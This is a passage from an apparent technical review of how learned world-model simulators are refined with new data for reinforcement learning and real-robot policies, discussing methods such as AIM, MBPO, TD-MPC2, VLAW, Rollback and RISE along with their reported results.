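Before collecting new data, developers can change how often training uses the data they already have. In Hansen and Wang's pretraining data, sampling evenly across tasks instead of frames raises the share of training samples from the 20 tasks with the least video from 0.7% to about 10%, so the simulator trains on each frame from those tasks roughly 14 times as often.

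Hansen and Wang continued training for 30,000 steps on this schedule. On held-back recordings from the 200 training tasks, the prediction gain rose by an average of 0.9 decibels, and the simulator became more sensitive to actions. Resampling the data for the dynamics network alone achieved most of this improvement. On the ten unseen tasks, the prediction gain hardly changed, from −12.4 to −12.5 decibels. Resampling can strengthen thin coverage only where some recordings already exist.

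### Rollouts from a less polished policy

Two policies with the same success rate can produce very different data. Suppose two policies each succeed in 50% of single attempts, but one succeeds half the time from every starting position, while the other always succeeds from half the positions and never from the rest. Given five attempts from each position, the first succeeds at least once from about 97% of positions and the second still from only 50%. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) uses this share of positions with at least one success in $k$ attempts, called pass@k, to track robot policies as they learn to imitate people. With long training, the single-attempt success rate often kept rising, while the rate for many attempts peaked earlier and then fell. The policies became more reliable where they already succeeded and lost rare successes elsewhere.

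Sun and colleagues then tested how this affects a simulator. They used 680 human demonstrations to train a policy for a real robot, which had to push a T-shaped block while seeing only through a camera on its wrist. They saved the policy after 46 passes through the data, when a measure of action errors suggested a good balance between variety and reliability, and again after 200 passes. Two simulators were then trained on the demonstrations, one with 200 added rollouts of the earlier policy and the other with 200 of the final policy. Both were tested on 100 rollouts from policies saved between those two points.

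The simulator trained on the earlier policy's rollouts predicted the first four frames with a PSNR of 27.9 decibels, against 26.8 for the other simulator. For the next four frames, which each simulator predicted from its own output, the figures were 25.2 and 24.1. The difference of 1.1 decibels in both cases means about 22% less squared error. The result is modest and comes from a single task, and Sun and colleagues didn't train a new policy in either simulator. The earlier policy was also more successful on this task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of skill. Still, it suggests that developers who finish training a policy before collecting data may miss a better time to collect it.

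### Collecting evidence about what actions do

Expert recordings can teach a simulator little about the effects of actions when the expert nearly always chooses the same action in a given situation. If an expert turns left at a junction in 99 cases out of 100, a simulator can predict nearly all the recordings correctly by assuming that the car goes left whatever the driver does. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures this weakness by the information that the action $A$ gives about the next state $S'$ given the present state $S$, or $I(A;S'\mid S)$. If each turn leads to a different road, the expert's recordings provide about 0.08 bits per visit to the junction, while those of a driver who turns each way half the time provide one bit.

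Bateman and colleagues prove that this quantity limits how much a simulator can gain from being given the action. They measure the gain as the simulator's prediction error when it has to average over possible actions, minus its error when it is given the action the agent took. On any distribution of states and actions, the gain can't exceed $I(A;S'\mid S)$ for that same distribution. The theorem allows for a simulator that learns from an expert and generalises correctly to other actions, but the expert's recordings provide little training signal for this.

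Their method, action influence maximization (AIM), rewards a data-collecting policy for each real transition with

$$\log\frac{q(a\mid s,s')}{\beta(a\mid s)}+\log\frac{\rho(s)}{d(s)}.$$

$\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the existing data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $q(a\mid s,s')$ is the probability of that action once the outcome $s'$ is known. The first term is large for a rare action with a distinctive result. If the outcome identifies the action for certain, the term is about 3 for an action that makes up 5% of the data and 0.05 for one that makes up 95%. The term is zero when the outcome is pure noise and so reveals nothing about the action, which avoids the problem with the die. The second term favours states that are rarer in the data, $d$, than in a target distribution $\rho$. The method collects 100 episodes, re-estimates these probabilities and repeats.

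In a simulated version of the task with the T-shaped block, Bateman and colleagues started with about 3,000 expert episodes and added 500 collected by AIM. They had each simulator predict 33 steps of a weak learner's behaviour, scored how much of the robot's tip and of the block it drew in the right place, and took the lower of the two scores. Adding the AIM episodes raised the result from 0.20 to 0.34, while a simulator trained on 300,000 expert episodes reached 0.22. Most of the mixed dataset's advantage over the larger expert one came from the robot's tip, since both scored 0.40 on the block alone.

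The advantage of the AIM episodes was also smaller for policies that behaved less like the expert. For a policy that pushes the block away from its goal, adding the AIM episodes raised the score from 0.15 to 0.17, while the score with 300,000 expert episodes was 0.20. A base set of 3,000 episodes that included recoveries from mistakes reached 0.23 without any AIM data. This agrees with the Super Mario experiment, where flawless play contained no examples of getting unstuck.

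Two older exploration methods didn't help here. Adding 500 episodes from an agent that sought prediction errors, or from one that learned a variety of distinct skills, left the weak learner's score slightly lower, at 0.19. Bateman and colleagues suggest that such agents record "islands" of experience far from the expert's, so the simulator has little data on the situations in between. AIM instead starts from variations on what the expert did and works outwards. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. Neither older method uses Plan2Explore's ensemble disagreement.

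In Four Rooms, a deterministic maze and the smallest environment, random actions from evenly distributed starting positions still gave the best simulator. They did much worse when every run began from the same position, so their success depended on the varied starts. A developer can arrange such starts in a maze but seldom with a robot.

### When are the policy's own data enough?

On-policy data are enough when the simulator's important errors draw the policy toward them, the model class can represent the correction, and real trials are practical. PILCO learned to swing up a pendulum from on-policy data. These data also suit small improvements to a policy that still varies its actions, because its rollouts include alternatives that the next policy is likely to choose. An almost deterministic policy provides little evidence about those alternatives, however often it runs.

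The agent needs broader data than its current policy provides when a better policy would do something the current one never tries. It also needs them when no simulator in the class is exactly right, because fitting only to the current policy's data favours accuracy in the situations that policy visits most. Ross and Bagnell's mix of half exploration data and half current-policy data addresses both problems if the exploration half covers what a good policy would do.

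In large environments, the experiments support filling that half with recordings that pass through the situations a competent policy meets and vary the actions there, rather than with data chosen for breadth alone. Suitable sources include human play, expert runs with mistakes and recoveries, and targeted exploration around them. Random actions are reasonable only if the environment is small or the developer can start runs anywhere. Curiosity is most useful where nobody can demonstrate the task but failed trials do little harm. If there are no demonstrations and a failed trial could injure someone, pessimism is safer, although the agent gives up anything useful it might have found in the gap.

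## Why do further rounds sometimes stop helping?

Another round can fail to help even when its data are well chosen. Training on new recordings can make the simulator less accurate on what it learned earlier, or its predictions can improve without leading to a better policy. The environment may also have changed since the first rounds. These problems need different fixes, and collecting more data can make some of them worse.

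### New recordings can erase old knowledge

Suppose a car simulator estimates tyre grip as $a+bw$, where $w$ is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. The true grip is 1 on a dry road and 0.5 on a wet one. The early recordings all come from dry roads, and training on them gives $a=1$ and $b=0$. The next recordings all come from wet roads, and the developers continue training on those alone. The prediction for a wet road is $a+b$, so gradient descent lowers both numbers equally until $a=0.75$ and $b=-0.25$. The wet prediction is now correct, but the dry one has fallen to 0.75, although no recording contradicted the old value.

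The model could have fitted both dry and wet roads with $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, but its dry-road predictions got worse because they share a parameter with the wet-road predictions. Neural networks share millions of parameters between situations, and the rollouts of a nearly deterministic policy can be as one-sided as recordings from a rainy day. The usual remedy is replay, mixing old recordings into every training batch. In the example, replay leads to the correct values because any fall in $a$ raises the error on the dry recordings.

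Replay can dilute new data in a long loop. If each batch samples evenly from all stored recordings, the newest round supplies only 1% of the training data after 100 rounds of equal size. Developers can avoid this by reserving a fixed share of each batch for new recordings.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, cites studies that measured forgetting in simulators trained on changing tasks, and others that compared how well earlier skills are retained after different updates. These studies measured task results, so they don't show whether a behaviour that was safe before an update remains safe after it. Hansen and Wang's fine-tuning experiment mixed in recordings of familiar tasks, and planning on those tasks improved with every source of new data. This indirectly supports replay, but every version in the comparison included the familiar recordings,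 so it doesn't show how much replay contributed.

### A small model trades one region for another

Replay can't help a model that is too simple to fit the old and new data together. Suppose the car simulator has no input for wetness and must use a single number for grip. The best fit by squared error is the average grip in the data. With 10% of the recordings from wet roads, that average is 0.95, and the squared error is 0.0025 on dry roads and about 0.2 on wet ones. If later rounds raise the wet share to 50%, the best fit is 0.75 and the squared error is 0.0625 on both. The wet error falls by more than two thirds, but the dry error becomes 25 times as large.

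A simulator with too little capacity to fit all its data can get worse in familiar situations as it improves in new ones, which can look like forgetting. Developers can tell the two problems apart by fitting a larger model to the same pool of data. If the error falls everywhere, capacity was the limit. The linear helicopter simulators faced this trade-off between familiar and new situations when the learned policies' data came to outnumber the expert's.

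In simulators that predict images, details irrelevant to the task can take up the model's capacity. Wang and colleagues describe work in which highly predictable visual distractions disrupted leading agents that use such simulators. Developers can use a larger model or train the simulator to favour the details that matter for reward. However, according to the survey, a detail can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for safety.

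### Better predictions without better control

Suppose route A takes 5 minutes and route B takes 4. One simulator predicts 5 for A and 5.5 for B, with an average squared error of about 1.1. Another predicts 8 for A and 7 for B, with an average squared error of 9. The agent picks the faster route with the less accurate simulator, because that simulator ranks the two routes correctly.

In 2020, Lambert and colleagues studied a problem they called objective mismatch. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Lambert's team found that a simulator's one-step likelihood, the usual training measure, need not correlate with how well the agent performs. A round of refinement can therefore reduce the prediction error but leave the policy no better, or make it worse.

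*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding planning to MR.Q, an agent with a learned model, lowered its performance. Planning does help another agent, TD-MPC2, even though its model is less accurate than MR.Q's.

One remedy is to train the simulator to predict only what planning requires. MuZero, for instance, predicts rewards, values and a policy for its search, without reconstructing what the agent would see. Such a simulator may lack the information needed for a different task. Developers can also test how each update affects decisions. Wang and colleagues propose running the old and new simulators on the same candidate plans and recording whether the update changes how the plans rank, which action is selected or which plans satisfy the safety constraints. An update can change the ranking without improving it, so the test also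 needs real outcomes.

### When imagined data hold the policy back

Imagined data can even prevent a policy from learning a task that it would learn from real data alone. The clearest evidence concerns MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019. MBPO starts its imagined rollouts from states in the real recordings and keeps them short, so that errors have little time to accumulate. An ensemble of networks predicts the next states and rewards. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that needs no simulator, then uses a mixture of real and imagined steps to train the policy and a critic, which is a network that estimates the return of each action. The agent continues to collect real data, and MBPO refits the ensemble at regular intervals.

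Without the imagined data, MBPO reduces to SAC, so comparing the two shows what the simulator contributes. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared them on two benchmarks that use the same physics engine, with identical settings and single-step imagined rollouts. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six tasks from OpenAI Gym. But on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never improved on a randomly initialised policy, although SAC did.

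Errors can't build up over a one-step rollout, so the researchers looked at the accuracy of single-step predictions. The error settled below 25% of the true value on the Gym tasks, but stayed above 25% on the failed tasks and above 100% for a one-legged hopper. On two of the failed tasks, the researchers varied the size of the networks and how they trained them, but the policy never improved, even when the prediction error fell.

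They then gave MBPO an exact simulator. It learned tasks it had previously failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Another possible cause was the amount of training, because MBPO updates its policy and critic 20 times per real step, compared with once for SAC, and such intensive training can reduce a network's ability to learn anything new. Resetting the simulator's parameters every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the policy and critic allowed MBPO to overtake ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but SAC with the same resets did even better on most tasks.

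The 2024 paper concluded that the gap between the benchmarks was fundamental. Its sequel, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), largely overturned that conclusion. It found seven complete failures among the 15 tasks and traced most of them to two details of the simulator's training.

One reason is the difference in scale between rewards and state variables. MBPO's networks predict the next state and the reward together, and training reduces the combined error. Rewards in the DeepMind tasks lie between 0 and 1, while state variables can be much larger. With a squared-error loss, a 10% error in a variable of size 10 adds 1 to the total, while a 10% error in a reward of 0.3 adds only 0.0009. On humanoid-stand, where a simulated body must stand up, the predicted rewards stayed near zero even when the real ones were much higher. Since the model generated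 95% of each training batch, the few correct rewards had little influence, and the critic greatly underestimated every action. The critic therefore gave the policy no signal towards better actions, so the new real data were poor too.

Second, MBPO predicts the change in the state and adds it to the current state, which is common practice because most variables change little in one step. On humanoid-stand, however, this approach made the simulator's predictions highly uncertain. The uncertainty fell when the simulator predicted the next state directly.

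The researchers tested both repairs on the seven failed tasks. Putting all the targets on the same scale brought modest gains, and direct prediction alone left the scores near random. With both repairs, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and did as well as before on the Gym tasks. Two related methods that penalise or reject uncertain imagined data also failed on humanoid-stand until the researchers added these repairs. A penalty does not fix rewards that are already too low, because it lowers them further.

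Doubling the width of the simulator's networks raised some scores further, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its main text reports the gain on the four-legged robot's tasks, while its appendix reports it only on the humanoid's. The two hopper tasks remained unsolved. Removing a contact sensor, whose signal jumps abruptly, let MBPO match SAC at standing but not at hopping. Training with the exact simulator hadn't matched SAC on the hopper in 2024 either, so prediction error is probably not the whole explanation.

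These failures show that success on one benchmark can depend on details such as the size of its rewards. They don't show that training on imagined data is unsound in general, since DreamerV3 also trains its policy this way and learns the DeepMind tasks from comparatively little real experience.

### A planner that never tests the value function

Some agents also use the simulator while acting. At each step, TD-MPC2 samples many short action sequences, rolls them out in its simulator and scores each by

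$$G=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h \hat r_h+\gamma^H\hat V(s_H).$$

The value function $\hat V$ estimates all the reward after the last simulated step $H$. The agent takes the first action of its chosen plan, then plans again. Running this search for every training example would be too slow, so TD-MPC2 trains $\hat V$ to predict the return of a separate policy network.

The planner collects the data, but the value function $\hat V$ describes a different policy. If the network favours an action that the planner never takes, and $\hat V$ overrates that action, the error persists because no recorded data contradict it. In most loops, an optimistic error leads the agent to try the overrated action, and the resulting data reveal the error, but here the planner can keep the agent from trying it.

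Further rounds can stop helping when planning steers the agent away from states whose values it overestimates, because it then collects no data to correct them. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can start on the left or right of a small graph with two end states, and it overestimates the value of the worse one. From the left, looking one step ahead takes the agent to the better end, so it never visits the overrated one. When it later starts on the right, the uncorrected error leads it to the worse end. A policy that simply followed the values would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the error.

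They also measured the error in TD-MPC2 by comparing $\hat V$ with the policy network's average return over 100 real episodes. The error was 15% for a hopper with four action variables, 231% for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61. They then added a term to the policy network's training that favours actions the planner has taken. This more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on a set of humanoid movement tasks, but helped only slightly on seven tasks from the DeepMind suite.

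Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, consider this mismatch a more serious obstacle than the simulator's errors. Let $\pi$ be the planner's policy and $\beta$ the policy network's. Each update of the value function $\hat Q$, which scores a state and an action, uses the value of the action expected next. Replacing $\beta$'s next action with $\pi$'s changes the update by at most

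$$\gamma\,\lVert\hat Q\rVert_\infty\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}(\pi\,\Vert\,\beta)},$$

where $\lVert\hat Q\rVert_\infty$ is the largest value in size and $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$, values up to 100 and a divergence of only 0.02, the limit is already about 20. This is a worst case, but it shows how a small difference between the policies can matter when values are large.

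This method replaces the planner with a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action sequence and improves it in small steps. It learns these steps from imagined rollouts, with a penalty on actions that are rare in the data. On eight tasks, the policy that acted stayed much closer to the reference policy than TD-MPC2's planner did. Across 121 tasks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives.

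But the experiments don't fully establish this explanation. In a test on 80 tasks with fixed data, the method scored 75.29 without the penalty, compared with 57.1 for TD-MPC2, so much of its advantage doesn't depend on keeping the policy close to the data. The advantage also shrank as the models grew. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to larger models being more accurate simulators, which makes the planner's search more effective. If so, simulator error still matters a good deal.

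Removing the planner can make value estimates less accurate. *Dream-MPC* tested TD-MPC2's value estimates on the behaviour of a stronger agent in a task with a running dog. When trained without its planner, TD-MPC2 greatly underestimated the value of that behaviour and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, probably because the planner's random samples led the agent to better actions. A planner can therefore help correct underestimates even if it leaves some overestimates in place.

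### When the environment changes

A simulator can encounter unfamiliar data because optimisation has changed the policy or because the environment has changed, and Wang and colleagues treat these causes separately. If only the policy has changed, old recordings still describe the environment accurately. Changes to the environment, such as worn tyres or a redesigned website, alter the transition probabilities, so some old recordings become inaccurate.

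Suppose route A has taken 5 minutes on each of 100 mornings, and then roadworks raise it to 9. The agent knows that route B takes 6. If it averages all its trips on A, it will make 34 more before the average exceeds 6 minutes, losing 3 minutes on each. An agent that averages only its last ten trips on A switches after three.

But discarding old data can cause forgetting. A window of ten trips will usually contain no example of something that happens once in 100 trips. The agent also can't learn from the window when the roadworks on A have ended, because by then it takes B every day. To find out, it has to try A again occasionally.

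Rerunning an earlier policy can help tell the two causes apart. If the simulator predicted that policy's old recordings well but predicts the new ones badly, the environment has probably changed. Developers can also watch for sudden prediction errors during normal operation. Domberg and Schildbach, whose work the survey describes, used such errors to detect changed dynamics in simulation and unexpected forces on a real quadcopter.

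Such an error doesn't reveal its cause, which may be a late sensor reading or an action that the robot never carried out. Supervised trials can easily produce the second kind. If the policy chooses to accelerate but a safety driver brakes, and the log pairs the policy's choice with the outcome, the simulator will learn that accelerating slows the car. The log should contain the action that reached the environment, unless the simulator is meant to model the policy and the driver together.

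### What to check before collecting more data

You can't tell from a low real return which of these problems caused it. Wang and colleagues trace a failure to the earliest error and treat later errors as its consequences. Applying this to the loop means checking the simulator before the policy.

The first step is to check the model's fit on held-back recordings from all rounds. The error needs to be reported separately for each round, and for rewards as well as states, because an overall average could hide a fault like MBPO's. If the error is high only in old rounds, the next step is to fit a fresh model of the same size to the whole pool. If the fresh model does better on the old rounds, forgetting is the likely cause. If it does no better, the remaining steps are to try a larger model or rescale the targets, and to check whether the same action in the same situation had different outcomes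 in early and late rounds.

The next check is to test the simulator on the latest on-policy data before training on them. If it fits the pool well but the new data poorly, either the policy has entered a region that the pool covers poorly or the environment has changed. Rerunning an earlier policy can help determine which.

The next check is to compare the simulated return with the real return from the same starting states. If the simulated return is much higher despite good one-step predictions, errors may be accumulating over the rollout, or the policy may be exploiting them. Shorter rollouts may help. If the agent has a value function, its estimates can also be compared with real returns, as Lin and colleagues did. It's also worth training once without simulated data. If the policy learns faster that way, it is better off without the current simulator.

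If the two returns agree but are both low, a stronger planner in the same simulator can help identify the cause. If it finds a better policy that also works in the real environment, the problem was the optimisation. If it finds nothing better, the simulator may be self-confirming, which only data from actions the policy doesn't take can reveal. More data from the current policy help mainly when the second check has found a gap in the states that policy now visits.

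## What has the loop achieved on real robots?

Several research groups ran the refinement loop on real robots in 2026, and most reported clear gains on a handful of tasks. In the study with the fullest comparison, two rounds raised the average success rate from 46% to 87%. A policy that learned from the same number of real rollouts without a simulator reached 75%. But when another group followed the same procedure on a simulated robot, success fell from 59% to 14%. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the simulator's predictions follow the robot's commands, including those that lead to failure.

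### Robot policies and the video models that simulate them

These studies use vision-language-action (VLA) policies. To build one, developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey, describe a robot policy as a probability distribution over the next $k$ actions:

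$$p(a_{t+1:t+k}\mid o_t,\ell).$$

Here $o_t$ contains the current camera images and joint positions, and $\ell$ is an instruction such as "stack the red block on the blue block". The policy outputs the $k$ actions as one chunk, which keeps the movement coherent and gives errors fewer chances to build up.

The simulator is an action-conditioned video model. It takes the current images and a chunk of actions and generates the frames the cameras would record next. Hou and colleagues stress that a plausible video is of little use for control if it doesn't match the actions.

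DayDreamer (2022) had already run the loop on physical robots with camera images, using the Dreamer approach. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *VLAW* that such earlier systems had limited model capacity and data, so they often learned the dynamics of a single task. Newer simulators start from large video models, and one simulator can cover several tasks.

Most robot recordings are demonstrations of a human operator completing the task, so simulators trained on them predict success too often. Suppose a gripper closes on a block in 1,000 recordings and the block rises in 980. A simulator that always shows the block rising is right for 98% of these recordings, but it is wrong half the time for a new policy that grips slightly off-centre and drops the block in half its attempts. The recordings contain few near misses, so training does little to teach the simulator which small differences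 in position separate a firm grip from a slip.

### The four steps of VLAW

VLAW, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the policy's own failures to correct this bias. The robot was a Franka Panda arm with a gripper, two fixed cameras and one camera on its wrist. The policy was π0.5, a large VLA model, and the simulator was Ctrl-World, a video model trained on the DROID collection of robot recordings. The researchers first trained the policy on 25 expert demonstrations for each of five task categories: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. Each round then had four steps:

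1. Run the policy on the real robot 50 times per category. A person records success or failure when resetting the scene.
2. Train the simulator further on all the real rollouts so far, including failures, together with the original DROID recordings.
3. Generate 500 imagined rollouts per category in the updated simulator, starting from real recorded situations. A reward model, which judges videos, picks out the successes.
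4. Train the policy to imitate the successful rollouts, both real and imagined.

Guo and colleagues ran two rounds, for a total of 500 real and 5,000 imagined rollouts. In step 2, the simulator minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{DROID}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{real}}$ is the prediction error on the new rollouts and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old recordings. The second term guards against forgetting and against overfitting to a small set of new data.

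In step 4, each successful rollout has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0, so the policy learns to repeat what it already does when it succeeds. The simulator mainly supplies more successes. At the start, the robot drew a complete circle in 22% of its attempts, so 50 real rollouts would contain about 11 successes, and 500 imagined ones would contain about 110 if the simulator were accurate. Guo and colleagues show a case in which the robot failed to grasp the scoop in reality, but a search through imagined rollouts from the same opening image found successful attempts. However, this method can't discover a technique that the policy never tries.

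The reward model was a vision-language model with four billion parameters, which took 16 frames of a rollout as input and estimated whether the robot had completed the task. With simple yes-or-no answers, it accepted 8 of the 18 failures in a check on 40 rollouts. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a rollout as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced how many failures it accepted. They also trained the model on the human success labels from the first round.

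### Replaying real failures in the simulator

To test the simulator, Guo and colleagues started it from a frame of a real recording and fed it five seconds of the recorded actions. They compared the predicted outcome with the real one on 50 clips of the robot handling an object, of which 30 showed successes and 20 showed failures.

| Simulator trained further on | Real failures predicted as successes | Real successes predicted as failures |
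|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| Expert demonstrations and policy rollouts | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

The policy's own rollouts almost eliminated the false successes but led to two more missed successes. This is a good trade-off for VLAW because a missed success only wastes a rollout. The policy imitates every imagined success that passes the reward model, so a false success teaches it an action that fails.

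The benefit is greatest when the policy is weak. In drawing, for example, the policy succeeds only 22% of the time. If the error rates in the table also applied to this task, only about a third of the successes predicted by the simulator trained on demonstrations alone would be real. Adding the policy's rollouts to the training data would raise that share to about 83%. This calculation leaves out the reward model's own mistakes, which could lower both figures.

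Picture quality also improved. On 256 clips from the wrist camera, the peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 19.9 to 21.8 decibels. It had been 16.3 decibels before any training on these tasks.

The test is small, and the simulator trained on the policy's rollouts also had more data in total, so the test doesn't show whether the failures made the difference or whether an equal number of extra demonstrations would have helped too. False successes fell sharply while missed successes rose slightly, which suggests that the failures mattered, since more demonstrations would be unlikely to make the simulator predict failure more often. The clips were random excerpts from real trajectories, and Guo and colleagues don't mention keeping them out of the training data. They also lasted only five seconds, while imagined rollouts ran for up to 20, which leaves more time for errors to accumulate.

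### How much did imagined data add?

The main baseline policy learned only from successful real rollouts and had the same number of real attempts per round. Each entry below is the success rate over 50 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Real data only, two rounds | VLAW, one round | VLAW, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62% | 88% | 80% | 92% |
| Wiping marks | 46% | 76% | 72% | 86% |
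| Opening a book | 56% | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| Scooping snacks | 44% | 74% | 72% | 92% |
| Drawing a circle | 22% | 56% | 68% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

Guo and colleagues' summary reports that VLAW gained 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, although the averages in their results differ by 40.8. They credit 11.6 points to the imagined rollouts, which is VLAW's margin over learning from real data alone. A method without a simulator gained 29 points, so most of the improvement came from practice on the real robot.

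Across all five tasks combined, the margin of 11.6 points is more than three times its standard error of about 3.5 points. But it comes mainly from scooping and drawing. The four-point differences in stacking and opening a book each amount to two trials out of 50. Part of the margin is also indirect, because VLAW's policy was already better after the first round and so collected more successful real rollouts in the second.

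In the table, VLAW after one round was about as good as the real-data method after two, so in this experiment the simulator's imagined data saved about 50 real rollouts per task, or 250 in all. If each attempt and reset took two minutes, that would be a little over eight hours of robot time.

Success on the drawing task fell when Guo and colleagues halved the number of imagined rollouts to 250, and it also fell when they left the 50 real rollouts out of the policy's training. Imagined data therefore worked best as a supplement to real data. Neither test kept the simulator fixed while the policy improved, so VLAW's results don't show how much of the gain came from refining the simulator.

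### What happens when the simulator stays fixed?

*Rollback* includes this test. Several of its researchers work at AgiBot, which makes the robot they used, so the results are a company's own claims. The three tasks were pulling wooden blocks out of a Jenga tower, tossing a ball into a bucket and playing tabletop curling against a person. Training took about eight hours per task with one robot.

The method relies on a simulator's ability to return to exactly the same moment, which a real environment can't do. It takes a real attempt, restores the simulator's state at an intermediate point, samples several chunks of actions there and continues each to the end. The value of a chunk is the share of its continuations that succeed. The policy learns from a grade between 1 and 5 that compares each chunk with the best alternative from the same point. If two thirds of one chunk's continuations succeed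 and one third of another's do, the chunks get grades of 5 and 3. Both start from the same state, so the difference reflects the actions chosen there rather than an easier starting position.

Real execution, search in the simulator, policy training and simulator updates all run at the same time rather than in separate rounds. Each simulator update uses all the real rollouts collected so far. It trains a small set of added parameters for 400 steps, then runs another 100 steps to keep video generation fast.

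The table below compares this loop with a version whose simulator was not updated after its initial training. It also includes RECAP, a method that learns from real rollouts without a simulator.

| Task | Trials per method | RECAP | Fixed simulator | Updated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block extraction | 150 | 56.0% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Ball tossing | 90 | 25.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Tabletop curling | 135 | 51.1% | 52.6% | 64.4% |

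In ball tossing and curling, training in the fixed simulator was hardly better than RECAP, and nearly all of the advantage over RECAP came from updating the simulator with real data. In block extraction, the fixed simulator already gave most of the benefit. The differences between fixed and updated simulators on individual tasks are at most about twice their standard errors, so no single task is conclusive. But over all 375 trials, success rose from 51% with the fixed simulator to 61% with the updated one, which is unlikely to be chance. This is the most direct evidence from these robot studies that refining the simulator improves the policy.

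The curling results also suggest why. In one episode, the fixed simulator moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge and brought another stone into the target while the real stone was still sliding. Such errors change the score, which changes the grades the policy learns from. When the researchers replayed 64 real episodes, the updated simulator's average pixel error was 13.0, compared with 19.5 for the fixed one. But the updated simulator had already trained on those episodes, so this comparison overstates how well it would predict new ones.

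Another weakness of the comparison with RECAP is that the loop may have benefited from more robot time. According to the paper, both methods had about eight hours of training with one robot. But the training curves for ball tossing and curling begin at exactly RECAP's final scores, and the text describes the RECAP policy as the starting point. If this is the same RECAP policy used in the comparison, the loop benefited from RECAP's robot time as well as its own. The comparison between fixed and updated simulators avoids this problem if both versions started from the same policy, as the paper says they did.

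The researchers also compared the robot with three people who tossed the ball and played curling by hand. The robot's final success rates were 40% for tossing and 64% for curling, while the people averaged 31% and 58%. Three people are too few to tell us much about human ability in general. Operators controlling the robot remotely achieved only 17% and 39%, however, which shows that the loop can take a policy well beyond its demonstrations.

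### A loop inside a simulator that never changes

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved its policy a great deal without adding new real data to the simulator. It repeats imagined rollouts and policy updates but fits the simulator only once, to recordings made beforehand, so it is not a refinement loop in the full sense. The recordings include expert demonstrations as well as successes and failures of an earlier policy, so the simulator starts with some coverage of mistakes.

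The simulator has two parts. A video model predicts the next frames, and a value model $V$ estimates how close the robot is to completing the task. The advantage of a chunk of $H$ actions is the average predicted progress minus the present progress:

$$A=\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}V(\hat o_{t+k})-V(o_t).$$

If the value model's estimate is 0.40 now and averages 0.46 over the predicted frames, the advantage is 0.06. The policy learns which actions go with high or low advantages, and on the robot it is prompted for those with the highest. Because the value model can score an unfinished attempt, the system doesn't have to simulate a whole task. It simulates at most two chunks from each recorded situation, which limits how much errors accumulate and how far the simulation drifts from real data.

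Yang and colleagues tested the method on sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing a backpack and closing a box. It succeeded 85% of the time on the bricks, 85% on the backpack and 95% on the box, compared with 50%, 40% and 60% for RECAP trained on the same kind of recorded data. Real recordings remained important during policy training. In a separate test on the bricks, the success rate fell from 50% to 5% when the share of recorded data in the training mix was reduced from 60% to 10%. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator can still produce physically implausible results in situations that are rare in its data.

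*Rollback* also tests a version of this method rebuilt with *Rollback*'s own simulator. On its three tasks, this version beat RECAP by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, compared with 35 to 45 points in the original study. The tasks and the simulator both differed, so the results don't contradict each other. A fixed simulator may be adequate when the recordings already contain the relevant failures and each imagined rollout stays close to the recordings. It is less likely to be adequate for a throw, where releasing the ball slightly earlier or later sends it somewhere new.

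Other designs differ in where the simulator's new data come from. According to *Rollback*, WoVR updates its simulator with real experience as part of the training loop and starts imagined rollouts from selected key frames. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that World-VLA-Loop also updates the policy and the simulator together. PlayWorld trains its simulator on a robot's autonomous play, to gain coverage from exploration as well as from attempts at the task. Some companies use learned simulators without such a loop. Google's Gemini Robotics team, for example, built one on the video model Veo as a substitute for real tests of a policy.

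### When imagined rollouts do not follow the commands

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported reproducing VLAW's procedure in RoboTwin, a physics simulator used in place of the real environment. They used Ctrl-World again, but with a different policy and a single task, rotating a QR code. The policy succeeded in 59 of 100 episodes at the start, 46 after one round and 14 after two.

The researchers found that some imagined rollouts only seemed to make progress, because the video showed a distorted arm or a gripper that disappeared. Others looked realistic but didn't match the commands. In a second task, the robot had to pick up a cup and empty it into a bin. When Chen and colleagues ran one sequence of the policy's actions in RoboTwin, the robot failed to pick up the cup, but given the same actions, the learned simulator showed it lifting the cup and pouring.

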